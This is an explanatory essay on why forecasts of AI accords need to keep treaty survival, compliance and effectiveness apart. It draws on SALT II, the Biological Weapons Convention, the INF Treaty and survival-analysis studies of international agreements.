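# Survival, compliance and effectiveness as separate outcomes in treaty base rates, and their use in forecasting AI accords

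## Three separate outcomes: staying in force, being obeyed, changing behaviour

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. States have made thousands of them, on subjects including weapons, trade, pollution and fisheries. People who forecast how a new treaty will fare usually start from how earlier ones fared. Some of these forecasts now concern AI accords, which are agreements between states that limit or regulate the development or use of AI.

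The question of whether an AI accord will last can mean at least three things. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sketches an accord in which the NATO states and China agree on an upper limit to the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. A forecaster could ask whether the accord will still be legally in force in ten years, whether the United States and China will keep their training runs under the limit, or whether they will train smaller systems than they would have without it. The answers can differ. In Finke's design the parties raise the limit in steps as they satisfy agreed conditions, and a high enough limit amounts to ending the agreement. With a limit that high, the accord would still be in force and every party would comply with it, but it would no longer restrict anyone's training.

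### From past treaties to a forecast

A base rate is the share of past cases in which a stated outcome occurred, and forecasters use it as a starting point before adjusting for the case at hand. Suppose 80 of 100 hypothetical arms control treaties were still in force after ten years. The base rate for ten-year survival is then 80%. Someone who counted only the treaties that every party obeyed would get a different number from the same 100.

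The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Forecasters have no set of past AI accords to count, so they use nuclear arms control, environmental treaties or trade agreements instead, and the choice can change the base rate considerably.

Pooling combines base rates from several reference classes into one number, usually a weighted average. With equal weights, rates of 80% and 40% give 60%. This is reasonable if both rates measure the same outcome. If the 80% is a survival rate and the 40% a compliance rate, the 60% is not the rate of any outcome.

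### The legal life of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules on how treaties begin and end. Signature alone often does not bind a state, because many treaties also require ratification, a later formal act by which the state consents to be bound. Before ratification, Article 18 requires a signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. The treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, which happens on the date or condition set in the text or, if the text sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention itself took more than ten years to enter into force, from its adoption in May 1969 to January 1980.

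A treaty can stop binding its parties in several ways. It can expire at the end of a fixed term. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight, according to Uppsala University (2026). A party can also withdraw, either on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no terms for withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two parties, but a treaty with many parties stays in force for the rest. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) describes the Trump administration's announcement in January 2026 that the United States was leaving the UN climate convention, which continues for everyone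 else. Parties can also suspend a treaty, which halts its duties without ending it, or replace it with a later one.

Even these facts can be in dispute. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. A treaty may also end because it has achieved its purpose or because a party wants out before it has, and a list of start and end dates does not distinguish the two.

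### What each outcome counts

Formal survival means that an agreement is still legally in force at a stated date, whether or not its parties comply with it. The unit of analysis is the agreement. Survival is the easiest of the three outcomes to record because it can be established from documents: the text, the ratifications and any notices of withdrawal. The choice of start date matters, because counting from signature rather than entry into force includes treaties that never entered into force.

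Compliance means that a party's conduct matches what the agreement requires, for whatever reason. The natural unit is one party's performance of one obligation over a stated period. A treaty with two parties and ten obligations each has twenty cases to assess each year, so a single verdict for the whole treaty depends on how the analyst combines them. Assessing compliance requires observing conduct and interpreting the text, and both are difficult. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, points out that states often write obligations loosely enough to permit several readings and behave ambiguously on purpose, and that the right denominator for a compliance rate is far from clear.

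The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury objects to the definition itself, arguing in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions* (1998) that compliance has no meaning apart from a theory of what law is and how it works, so people with different theories mean different things by the word. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general account of why states obey law, but less so for a forecaster, who can choose a definition, provided that everyone whose numbers go into the forecast used the same one.

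Effectiveness means that the agreement changes conduct in the intended direction, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). The unit is the conduct of a party or group of parties. The measure is the difference between actual conduct, such as tonnes emitted or missiles deployed, and an estimate of the counterfactual. Effectiveness is the hardest of the three outcomes to establish because nobody can observe the counterfactual. The time span should begin before the treaty does, since the analyst needs to know where conduct was already heading.

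Implementation is often confused with compliance. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines implementation as putting commitments into practice by passing laws, writing regulations, creating institutions and enforcing rules. A state can do all of this and still miss its target. It can also comply without implementing anything, if the treaty asks only for what the state was already doing. Many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no plans for nuclear weapons, so keeping their promise took no effort.

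Changing behaviour is also different from solving the underlying problem. Many people call a treaty effective when it solves the problem, but Raustiala sets that meaning aside because so many other forces act on a problem that nobody can isolate the treaty's effect. Behaviour can change even while the problem grows, and Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), gives an example in *SALT Treaties*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles, and Garthoff credits it with preventing a costly race to deploy them. The two governments had also hoped that it would slow the build-up of offensive missiles, but it did not.

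None of the three outcomes guarantees another. The table gives an instance of each of five combinations.

| Agreement and date | In force? | Obeyed? | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pollution treaties in former Soviet states, 1990s | Yes | Yes | No; the economy had collapsed |
| ABM Treaty, 1986 | Yes | Not by the Soviet Union | Yes |
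| Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet Union, 1986 | Yes | No | No |
| SALT II, 1985 | No | Largely | A little |

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after it had removed a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, so a treaty can be effective without surviving. The pollution treaties are Raustiala's example, and he finds the same pattern in whaling quotas that matched what the industry wanted to catch. For the third and fourth rows, the finding of a Soviet violation comes from the American government, in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, an order that Reagan signed and the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. The directive cites a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and an offensive biological weapons programme.

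The "yes" for the ABM Treaty's effect is the least certain entry. Garthoff also reports that both governments doubted whether existing defences were worth their cost, and that the United States mothballed its permitted site in 1975 as too expensive, so some of the restraint would probably have happened without a treaty.

### SALT II, a treaty that never entered into force

SALT II was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their long-range nuclear missile launchers and bombers. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Its text, archived online by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, provided for it to enter into force when the two sides exchanged ratifications and to expire on 31 December 1985, unless a further agreement replaced it sooner. According to the Federation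 of American Scientists, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate majority leader on 3 January 1980 to delay consideration of the treaty. The Senate never approved it. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* lists the treaty as never in force and superseded by START I in 1991.

Carter, and later Reagan, nevertheless promised to observe the terms of SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to the reference page *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. These were political pledges. SALT II had no parties, so nobody could comply with it as a matter of treaty law, but we can still compare what the two governments did with what the text required.

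The comparison starts with the holdings each side declared in the signed documents, as of the day of signature. Adding up the categories gives the following totals.

| Ceiling in the treaty | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers (2,400 until 1981) | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
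| 1,200 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 launchers of land-based multiple-warhead missiles | 550 | 608 |

Only the first ceiling required cuts, which were small for the United States and larger for the Soviet Union. The other three allowed further building.

The United States complied with the SALT agreements until late 1986. In *National Security Decision Directive 173*, a secret order of June 1985 published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan judged that the country had "scrupulously lived within" both agreements. He disliked SALT II, though he was also assessing his own government's conduct. In the same order he described the Soviet record as mixed, with some provisions observed and others broken. The alleged violations included the SS-25, a second new type of intercontinental missile when SALT II allowed only one, and the encryption of test data in a way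 that hindered verification. The Soviet government maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of an older missile.

Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, gave him a more precise account of the numerical limits in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He reported in the spring of 1986 that the Soviet Union was still dismantling multiple-warhead systems to make room for new ones, as SALT procedures required, but had exceeded the limit on the total number of launchers and bombers. That limit was the only one in the table that required a real cut. A defender of the Soviet position could answer that the treaty timed the first round of cuts from its entry into force, and it never entered into force.

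Observing SALT II also required little of the United States for a long time. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* observed in 1985 that the country was only then reaching one of the treaty's limits. That year the navy gave up a Poseidon missile submarine to offset a new Trident. Two more Poseidons were due to go in May 1986, and Poindexter noted that both were old, had exhausted reactor cores and had long been scheduled for retirement. He warned that this would change in November, when the air force would fit its 131st bomber with cruise missiles and there would be no submarine at the end of its life to retire in exchange.

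In his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* of 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He gave Soviet violations as the main reason, and added that the treaty would have expired by then even if the Senate had approved it. The 131st nuclear B-52 entered service on 28 November and took the United States past the ceiling of 1,320. *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*, in the Los Angeles Times, counted seven years of American observance before that. The timing fits Reagan's explanation, but it fits equally well with a simpler one, that the United States kept to the limits until they began to restrict its plans. Garthoff adds that both sides went on observing the main constraints in practice even after 1986.

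A study of treaties in force would omit SALT II, while a study of signed treaties would count it as a failure. On compliance, the United States passes until November 1986, and whether the Soviet Union passes depends on the provision.

The treaty's effect on behaviour is harder to judge. The British government told Parliament in July 1986 that the Soviet Union had withdrawn older systems as it deployed new ones in order to stay within the limits (Hansard, 1986). If so, the ceilings removed some launchers that Moscow might otherwise have kept. But according to Poindexter, Admiral Crowe, the most senior American officer, thought that keeping to the constraints would make only a marginal difference to either side's military capability. The treaty also counted launchers and bombers, with only loose limits on how many warheads each could carry. By Reagan's figures, warheads on Soviet ballistic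 missiles rose from about 7,000 at the signing to more than 9,000 in 1986, while the number of multiple-warhead launchers grew to within a few of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings.

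## Two opposite cases: the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty

Unlike SALT II, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty both entered into force, and both lasted more than thirty years. Each banned a whole category of weapon, rather than setting a ceiling, and required its owners to destroy what they had. The BWC is still in force, although the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, violated it on an enormous scale from the start. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, long after its parties had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors.

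### The BWC's legal survival

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, the treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons designed to deliver them. Parties had nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. Research on defences against biological attack remains legal and often involves the same pathogens as weapons research.

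The Biological Weapons Convention has no expiry date. According to NTI, a party may leave on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it describes the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests. No party has ever left, and membership has grown. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* lists 144 members in about 2002. Comoros and Kiribati brought the total to 189 in 2025, according to *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Other counts differ by one, partly because the United States does not recognise Palestine's accession. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

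A study of treaty survival would therefore record the BWC as a success in every year since 1975.

### The Soviet programme

In 1973, after the Soviet Union had signed the BWC but before it ratified the treaty, Leonid Brezhnev issued a secret decree to modernise and expand the country's biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did some real pharmaceutical research as cover. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* estimates that the programme employed about 65,000 people at its height, including 30,000 to 40,000 at Biopreparat. The defence ministry employed about 15,000 more and controlled the stockpiles. Another 10,000 scientists at the agriculture ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

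Soviet scientists assessed about fifty agents for military use and turned about a dozen into weapons against people. The programme produced tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox a year to keep stockpiles at quota. Its managers hid its full scope even from senior members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

Outsiders learned of this slowly. In 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which infected at least 77 people and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western analysts doubted the story, and the American government reported Soviet violations of the BWC to Congress in January 1984. But Western governments underestimated the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who worked at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's first deputy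 director, defected to the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and banned offensive work by decree, and a team of Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson visited Sverdlovsk and traced the outbreak to the military facility.

A compliance record compiled from public sources in 1978 would have shown no proven Soviet violation, while one compiled in 1993 would have shown nearly two decades of violations. The earlier record would have missed the violations of the 1970s because defectors had not yet disclosed them. The detection probability, the chance that a violation is found and recorded, was plainly low for most of this period.

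The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to settle the remaining doubts through mutual visits. The process ended in 1996 without a final verdict on Russian compliance, partly because the three governments could not agree on visits to military sites.

### Iraq, and the accusations of 2025

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until after the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors then uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had run while only a signatory. The Arms Control Association calls this a violation of Iraq's commitments as a signatory, but those are weaker than a party's, and a study limited to parties would leave the programme out. The inspectors worked under terms that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat, not under the BWC.

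The most detailed public accusations today come from the U.S. State Department (2025). In its April report on arms control compliance, it found that Russia and North Korea both have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the treaty. The department says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is modernising old Soviet facilities, including a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad.

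In the report, the department describes "concerns" about China and Iran but does not find a current violation by either. It cites Chinese military research on toxins and says there is no available evidence that China ever destroyed the offensive programme the United States believes it ran until at least the late 1980s. The department concedes that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted public health and defence research from prohibited work.

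None of the four accepts that it has such a programme. Russia says that it has no biological weapons and that the Soviet programme is over. It also accuses Ukraine of breaking the treaty. In June 2026 the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev said that newly published American intelligence documents proved this, according to Feshchuk's *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии* on the state broadcaster's site Vesti. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that China has always supported a complete ban. Iran has told the other parties that it carried out some defensive studies but had no biodefence programme. North Korea last filed a declaration in 1990, in which it reported nothing relevant.

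Outsiders have little evidence for judging between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the American report for offering little evidence, and the 2025 edition also omits the intelligence behind many of its conclusions. Even the number of accused states can depend on editorial choices. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) noted that the 2018 edition covered only Russia under the BWC, while the 2019 edition added profiles of other countries. Yet the State Department now writes that it has addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993, perhaps in classified versions.

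Taken at face value, the American findings imply a very high compliance rate. The United States counted 186 parties at the end of 2024. About 99% complied if two were in violation, and about 98% if China and Iran were as well. This calculation gives Tuvalu the same weight as Russia and assumes that every state Washington has not accused is compliant.

The annual declarations that parties have exchanged since the late 1980s do not fill the gap. They are politically but not legally binding, and just over 110 parties, about six in ten, filed them in 2024. China has filed every year since 1989 without disclosing any past offensive programme. Russia also files, and consistently reports that it has nothing new to declare about its biodefence research.

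### Why the compliance record stays uncertain

The BWC has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which can investigate. But Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation, and the Council has never carried one out. In 2022 Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, ten members abstained, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Since all three opponents hold vetoes, Russia would have lost even with a majority. Russia would presumably veto an investigation into any complaint against it.

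Without inspections, it is also hard to clear a falsely accused state. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts to the region, but according to NTI neither reached a conclusion. This shows how much such investigations depend on arriving early and getting full access to the sites and victims.

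From January 1995 to July 2001, governments tried to add inspections to the treaty by negotiating a legally binding protocol in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a 210-page compromise text in 2001. As Tucker describes it, the draft would have required states to declare facilities capable of making biological weapons, opened those facilities to routine visits, and let any member request a short-notice investigation of a suspect site or outbreak.

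All 56 participating countries had to agree. The new Bush administration reviewed the text, listed 37 serious problems and rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose legitimate biodefence work and commercial secrets without stopping a determined violator. Other governments thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. Tóth saw no sense in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. A review conference in 2002 ended without agreement on any verification measures.

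The American objection that inspectors would miss violations had some merit. Chemical weapons take tons of material to matter in a war, but a small quantity of a pathogen can be enough, and modern fermenters can grow it from a seed culture in days. Tucker adds that advanced plants have cleaning systems that could remove every trace within hours. Many of the same organisms are used in vaccines and medical research, so whether holding them is a violation may depend on the holder's intent. The negotiators therefore hoped to deter cheating by making it more complicated, and did not design the protocol to detect violations as reliably as the inspection systems for nuclear or chemical weapons do. If the protocol were in force, the compliance record would probably be better than it is now but would still have large gaps.

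The current effort to strengthen the treaty began in December 2022, when the parties set up a working group. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, according to the United Nations (2024). After the group's ninth session, in August 2026, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a proposed body to review scientific developments, but also a deep dispute over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. The parties had five days of negotiation left when the last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and they had not yet agreed on the final report. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, they were then discussing a path towards stronger compliance and verification, which falls short of an inspection system. Any recommendations will go to a review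 conference in 2027.

### Did the BWC change what states do?

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, before the BWC entered into force. So the treaty did not cause that decision, though it may have made it harder for later presidents to reverse. The Soviet Union was expanding its programme as it joined. There is little sign in either superpower's conduct that the treaty restrained it. The treaty may have changed how the Soviet programme looked from outside, since Biopreparat's civilian front served to avert foreign suspicion.

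Critics can also cite Tucker's estimate that the number of countries that had biological weapons or were actively pursuing them rose from five when the treaty entered into force to roughly a dozen in about 2002, including some parties to the treaty. If he is right, the treaty did not stop the spread of these weapons, but it may have slowed it. Biotechnology reached many more countries in those years, and nobody knows how many would have used it for weapons without the ban.

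Tucker's dozen included states outside the treaty and states still seeking weapons, so the difference between that figure and the two programmes that Washington alleged in 2025 is not evidence of a steep fall since then.

Supporters of the treaty point to the norm against biological weapons that has developed around it. No government says it has them or a right to them, and those accused of having them deny it. The parties declared in 2011 that the convention effectively prohibits the use of such weapons in all circumstances. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the working group in December 2026 that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for over fifty years.

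The history of chemical weapons gives this view some support. No global treaty banned their possession until the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and by the late 1980s both the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged stocks of tens of thousands of tons. No state has acknowledged a current biological arsenal since 1975. The difference in law is a plausible reason, but so is a difference in military value, since governments lose little by renouncing a weapon their generals do not much want. The Soviet armed forces worried that germs used on a battlefield could infect their own troops, and planned to use the most contagious ones only against distant targets such as enemy cities.

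The most useful evidence would come from the archives of governments that considered biological weapons. If the norm restrains states, the archives should contain cases in which officials dropped a militarily sound plan because of the treaty. If the treaty matters little, they should show officials deciding on the basis of cost, usefulness and what rivals were doing, and discussing the treaty mainly as a reason for secrecy. The dates of programmes would also help, because an effective treaty should lead new members to close programmes, or never start them, more often than similar countries that stay outside. But almost no countries remain outside for comparison, and countries with no interest in such weapons had the least reason to hesitate before joining.

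For now, there is better evidence that the BWC led states to hide their biological weapons and deny having them than that it led them to give the weapons up.

### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Both countries destroyed theirs within the three years the treaty allowed.

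| Missiles destroyed by June 1991 | Number |
|---|---|
| Soviet SS-20 | 654 |
| Soviet SS-12 | 718 |
| Soviet SS-23 | 239 |
| Soviet SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 |
| Soviet SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |
| **Soviet total** | **1,846** |
| American ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| American Pershing II | 234 |
| American Pershing IA | 169 |
| **American total** | **846** |

These numbers are far more reliable than any for the BWC, because each side sent inspectors to check the other's declared stocks and watch their destruction. The treaty also allowed each side up to 20 short-notice inspections of declared sites a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Inspectors kept a constant watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided,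 while the ban continued without a time limit.

The compliance dispute concerned a missile that Russia developed later. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it afterwards identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said Russia had flown it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. They said Russia had then flown the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. Each kind of test could look legal alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

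Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, and displayed the missile near Moscow in January 2019. The display proved little, because observers can't determine a missile's range from its casing. Moscow also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly because the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania resembled naval launchers that fire cruise missiles. In December 2018 the NATO allies backed the American finding that Russia had violated the treaty. Their agreement gives the finding some support, but they were allies of the United States and much of the evidence was secret.

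The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing Russia's violation as its legal ground, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Donald Trump had also complained about China, which was never a party and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. As with SALT II, a superpower left after accusing the other side of cheating, when the limits had also become inconvenient for its own plans.

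Russia then made a political pledge, with no inspections, not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the pledge, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. Russia had already fired an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024.

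The evidence for effectiveness is much stronger for the INF Treaty than for the BWC. NATO had decided in 1979 to station 572 new missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet Union's three-warhead SS-20s, and deployment was well under way when Reagan and Gorbachev signed. Neither side was about to scrap its newest missiles without a treaty. But the total number of missiles destroyed overstates the treaty's effect, because the 155 SS-4s and SS-5s were old weapons that the Soviet Union was already replacing. The parties could also keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed, and could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

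The treaty's effect after 1991 is less certain. That autumn, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced large withdrawals of other short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and in December the Soviet Union broke up. Some of the missiles that the INF Treaty removed might have been withdrawn in the same way. The treaty still seems to have had some effect, however, because the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a previously forbidden range on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended.

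### How the two treaties rank

| | BWC | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, after 51 years | No; it lasted 31 years |
| Obeyed? | Not by the Soviet Union; today not by Russia or North Korea, according to the United States | Yes while the missiles were being destroyed; later not by Russia, according to the United States |
| Changed conduct? | Disputed | Yes, though less certainly after 1991 |
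| Weapons destroyed under the treaty's own inspections | None; it has no inspections | 2,692 missiles |

The BWC is still in force and the INF Treaty is not, so the BWC ranks higher on survival to today. The INF Treaty ranks higher on weapons destroyed in front of inspectors, with 2,692 against none for the BWC. The survival ranking also depends on the date used. Both treaties lasted at least thirty years, with the BWC reaching that mark in 2005 and the INF Treaty in 2018.

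The BWC has a higher compliance rate than the INF Treaty, which is odd given its history. According to US findings, about 99% of BWC parties comply, while in 2018 one of the two main parties to the INF Treaty was in violation, a compliance rate of 50%. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members that never wanted the weapons raise the BWC's rate.

A forecaster who put both treaties in one reference class would get a success rate of 50% whether success meant that a treaty is still in force or that inspectors saw weapons destroyed. Only the BWC meets the first definition, and only the INF Treaty meets the second.

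## How survival rates are calculated and what they leave out

A survival rate depends on the date a study closes, as the examples of the BWC and the INF Treaty showed. Researchers have good methods for handling this, mostly borrowed from medical studies that compare how long patients live. These methods deal with when agreements end, but many survival figures don't show whether an ending was a failure or whether a surviving agreement still has any effect.

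### From a share to a yearly rate

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended. The oldest had two centuries in which to end and the youngest only ten years, so the 39% is not the chance that an organization ends within any particular period and cannot be used as a yearly rate.

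Survival analysis supplies the missing period. A survival curve gives the share of a group still in force after one year, two years and so on. It starts at 100% and can only fall or stay level. The hazard rate is the chance that an agreement ends in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the share surviving after *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

If half of a group of treaties ends within 30 years, at a constant annual rate *h*, then e^(−30h) = 0.5, so *h* is ln(2)/30, or about 2.3% a year. Ten-year survival is e^(−0.23), or about 79%. Dividing 50% by 30 years gives only 1.7% a year, which is too low because each year's endings come from a shrinking group. By year 20, only 63% of the original treaties remain.

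Most real groups also contain agreements that are still in force when the data stop. Statisticians call these agreements censored, because researchers know only the minimum time they lasted. For example, a study that closes in 2020 might cover 100 agreements, 50 from 1990 and 50 from 2015. If five from each group end within five years and nine more of the older group end later, 19% have ended, which suggests 81% survival. But the 45 surviving agreements from 2015 are only five years old, so they could not yet have ended at age ten or twenty. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each agreement for as long as researchers could observe it. All 100 count towards the first five years, which 90% survive. Only the 45 older agreements still in force count towards the next 25 years, which 36 of them, or 80%, survive. Multiplying the two rates gives 30-year survival of 72%.

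This assumes that agreements from 2015 will age as those from 1990 did, which nobody can check in 2020.

Averaging the lifespans of only those organizations that have ended underestimates how long organizations last. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, the organizations that ended did so at an average age of 23, and about half of them ended within twenty years of their founding. She points out that this average is not the life expectancy of an international organization, because it omits every organization still operating. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

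### Why the hazard is rarely constant

The hazard often changes with age. In the same data, organizations ended fastest in their first thirty years, more slowly after that, and at a roughly steady rate from about age fifty. Age may make organizations safer, but a group's hazard can also fall simply because its most fragile members end first. Suppose half of a group has a hazard of 10% a year and the other half 1%. The average starts at 5.5%. After thirty years most of the fragile half has gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.6%, although each survivor's own hazard is unchanged. A forecaster who applies the hazard of a group of mostly old treaties to a new one will therefore probably be too optimistic.

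The historical period matters at least as much. About 5% of existing organizations ended in the 1980s, or roughly 0.5% a year, compared with 29% in the 1940s, or roughly 3.4% a year. Endings also rose in the 1910s with the First World War, in the 1930s with the Depression, and in the 1990s with the end of the Cold War. A single average overstates the risk in quiet decades and understates it in turbulent ones, and a ten-year forecast will mostly cover one or the other.

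The constant-hazard formula does not work for treaties with a fixed term. A treaty written to last ten years may have little risk of ending before its final day, when it ends unless the parties extend it.

### American agreements since 1982

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) provides the most detailed survival figures for agreements, as opposed to organizations. It covers 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. International law calls all of them treaties, but American law uses the word only for agreements that need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which made up only 5% of the total. The rest were executive agreements, which Congress usually authorises by ordinary legislation, often in advance, though the president can make some alone.

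Nyarko recorded an agreement as ended when it was on *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's yearly list, one year and missing the next. This method is simple and mostly accurate, but the list can lag. The START I nuclear treaty expired in December 2009 and was still on the list for 2010. He stopped at 2012 because the department issued no separate lists for the next two years.

About 20% of the agreements ended over the whole study period. Nyarko reports that the average agreement was in force for 15.26 years of that period, which makes about 122,000 agreement-years. Dividing the roughly 1,600 endings by that total gives a hazard of about 1.3% a year.

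He compared the two kinds of agreement using a Cox model, which estimates how much a given feature multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes over time. He controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. Senate treaties lasted longer in every version of the model, with a hazard around 30% of that for executive agreements.

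Nyarko then drew survival curves for a typical case, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan. Over the roughly thirty years of the study, the chance of ending was 14% for a Senate treaty and about 40% for an executive agreement. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards, the yearly hazards added together, of 0.15 and 0.5. Nyarko's text confusingly presents the cumulative hazards as probabilities, giving 15% and 50% as the risk over the whole period, and describes the 14% and 40% as the risk at the end of the period for agreements that had lasted until then. All four numbers describe the same two curves.

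| | Senate treaty | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within about 30 years | 14% | 40% |
| Yearly hazard, if constant | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Ten-year survival, if constant | 95% | 84% |

It is easy to leave out the time horizon when quoting these figures. A forecaster who treated the 40% as a ten-year risk would overstate that risk by a factor of two and a half.

### Does lasting longer mean being more reliable?

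Nyarko was interested in duration mainly as a measure of reliability. He considered comparing compliance instead, but judged it too hard to define and verify, and saw no good way to compare a breach of a tax treaty with a breach of a nuclear treaty. A working-paper version of his study gives three reasons for using durability instead of compliance.

He argues that reliability can mean the ability to withstand political and economic shocks, and that shocks accumulate with time, so agreements that withstand them will last longer. That is plausible where shocks end agreements. But an agreement can also last because it required little, or because a party that broke it saw no need to leave, as with the Soviet Union and the BWC. A fairer test would compare agreements that met the same shock. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did something like this for the First World War, which 31 of 47 organizations survived.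 Even there, survival could overstate an organization's ability to keep working, and it is a still poorer guide to its members' willingness to keep promises. A European conference on railway standards survived on paper, but the struggle between France and Germany left it deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938.

Nyarko also points out that duration can be measured objectively, while judging how severe a shock was and how well an agreement held up takes many subjective decisions. He is right, and this explains why so many researchers count years, but it gives no reason to think that duration tracks reliability. Duration is also an incomplete measure, because a list of agreements in force doesn't show whether anyone still uses them. Nyarko accepts in the published version that active reliance on an agreement cannot be observed.

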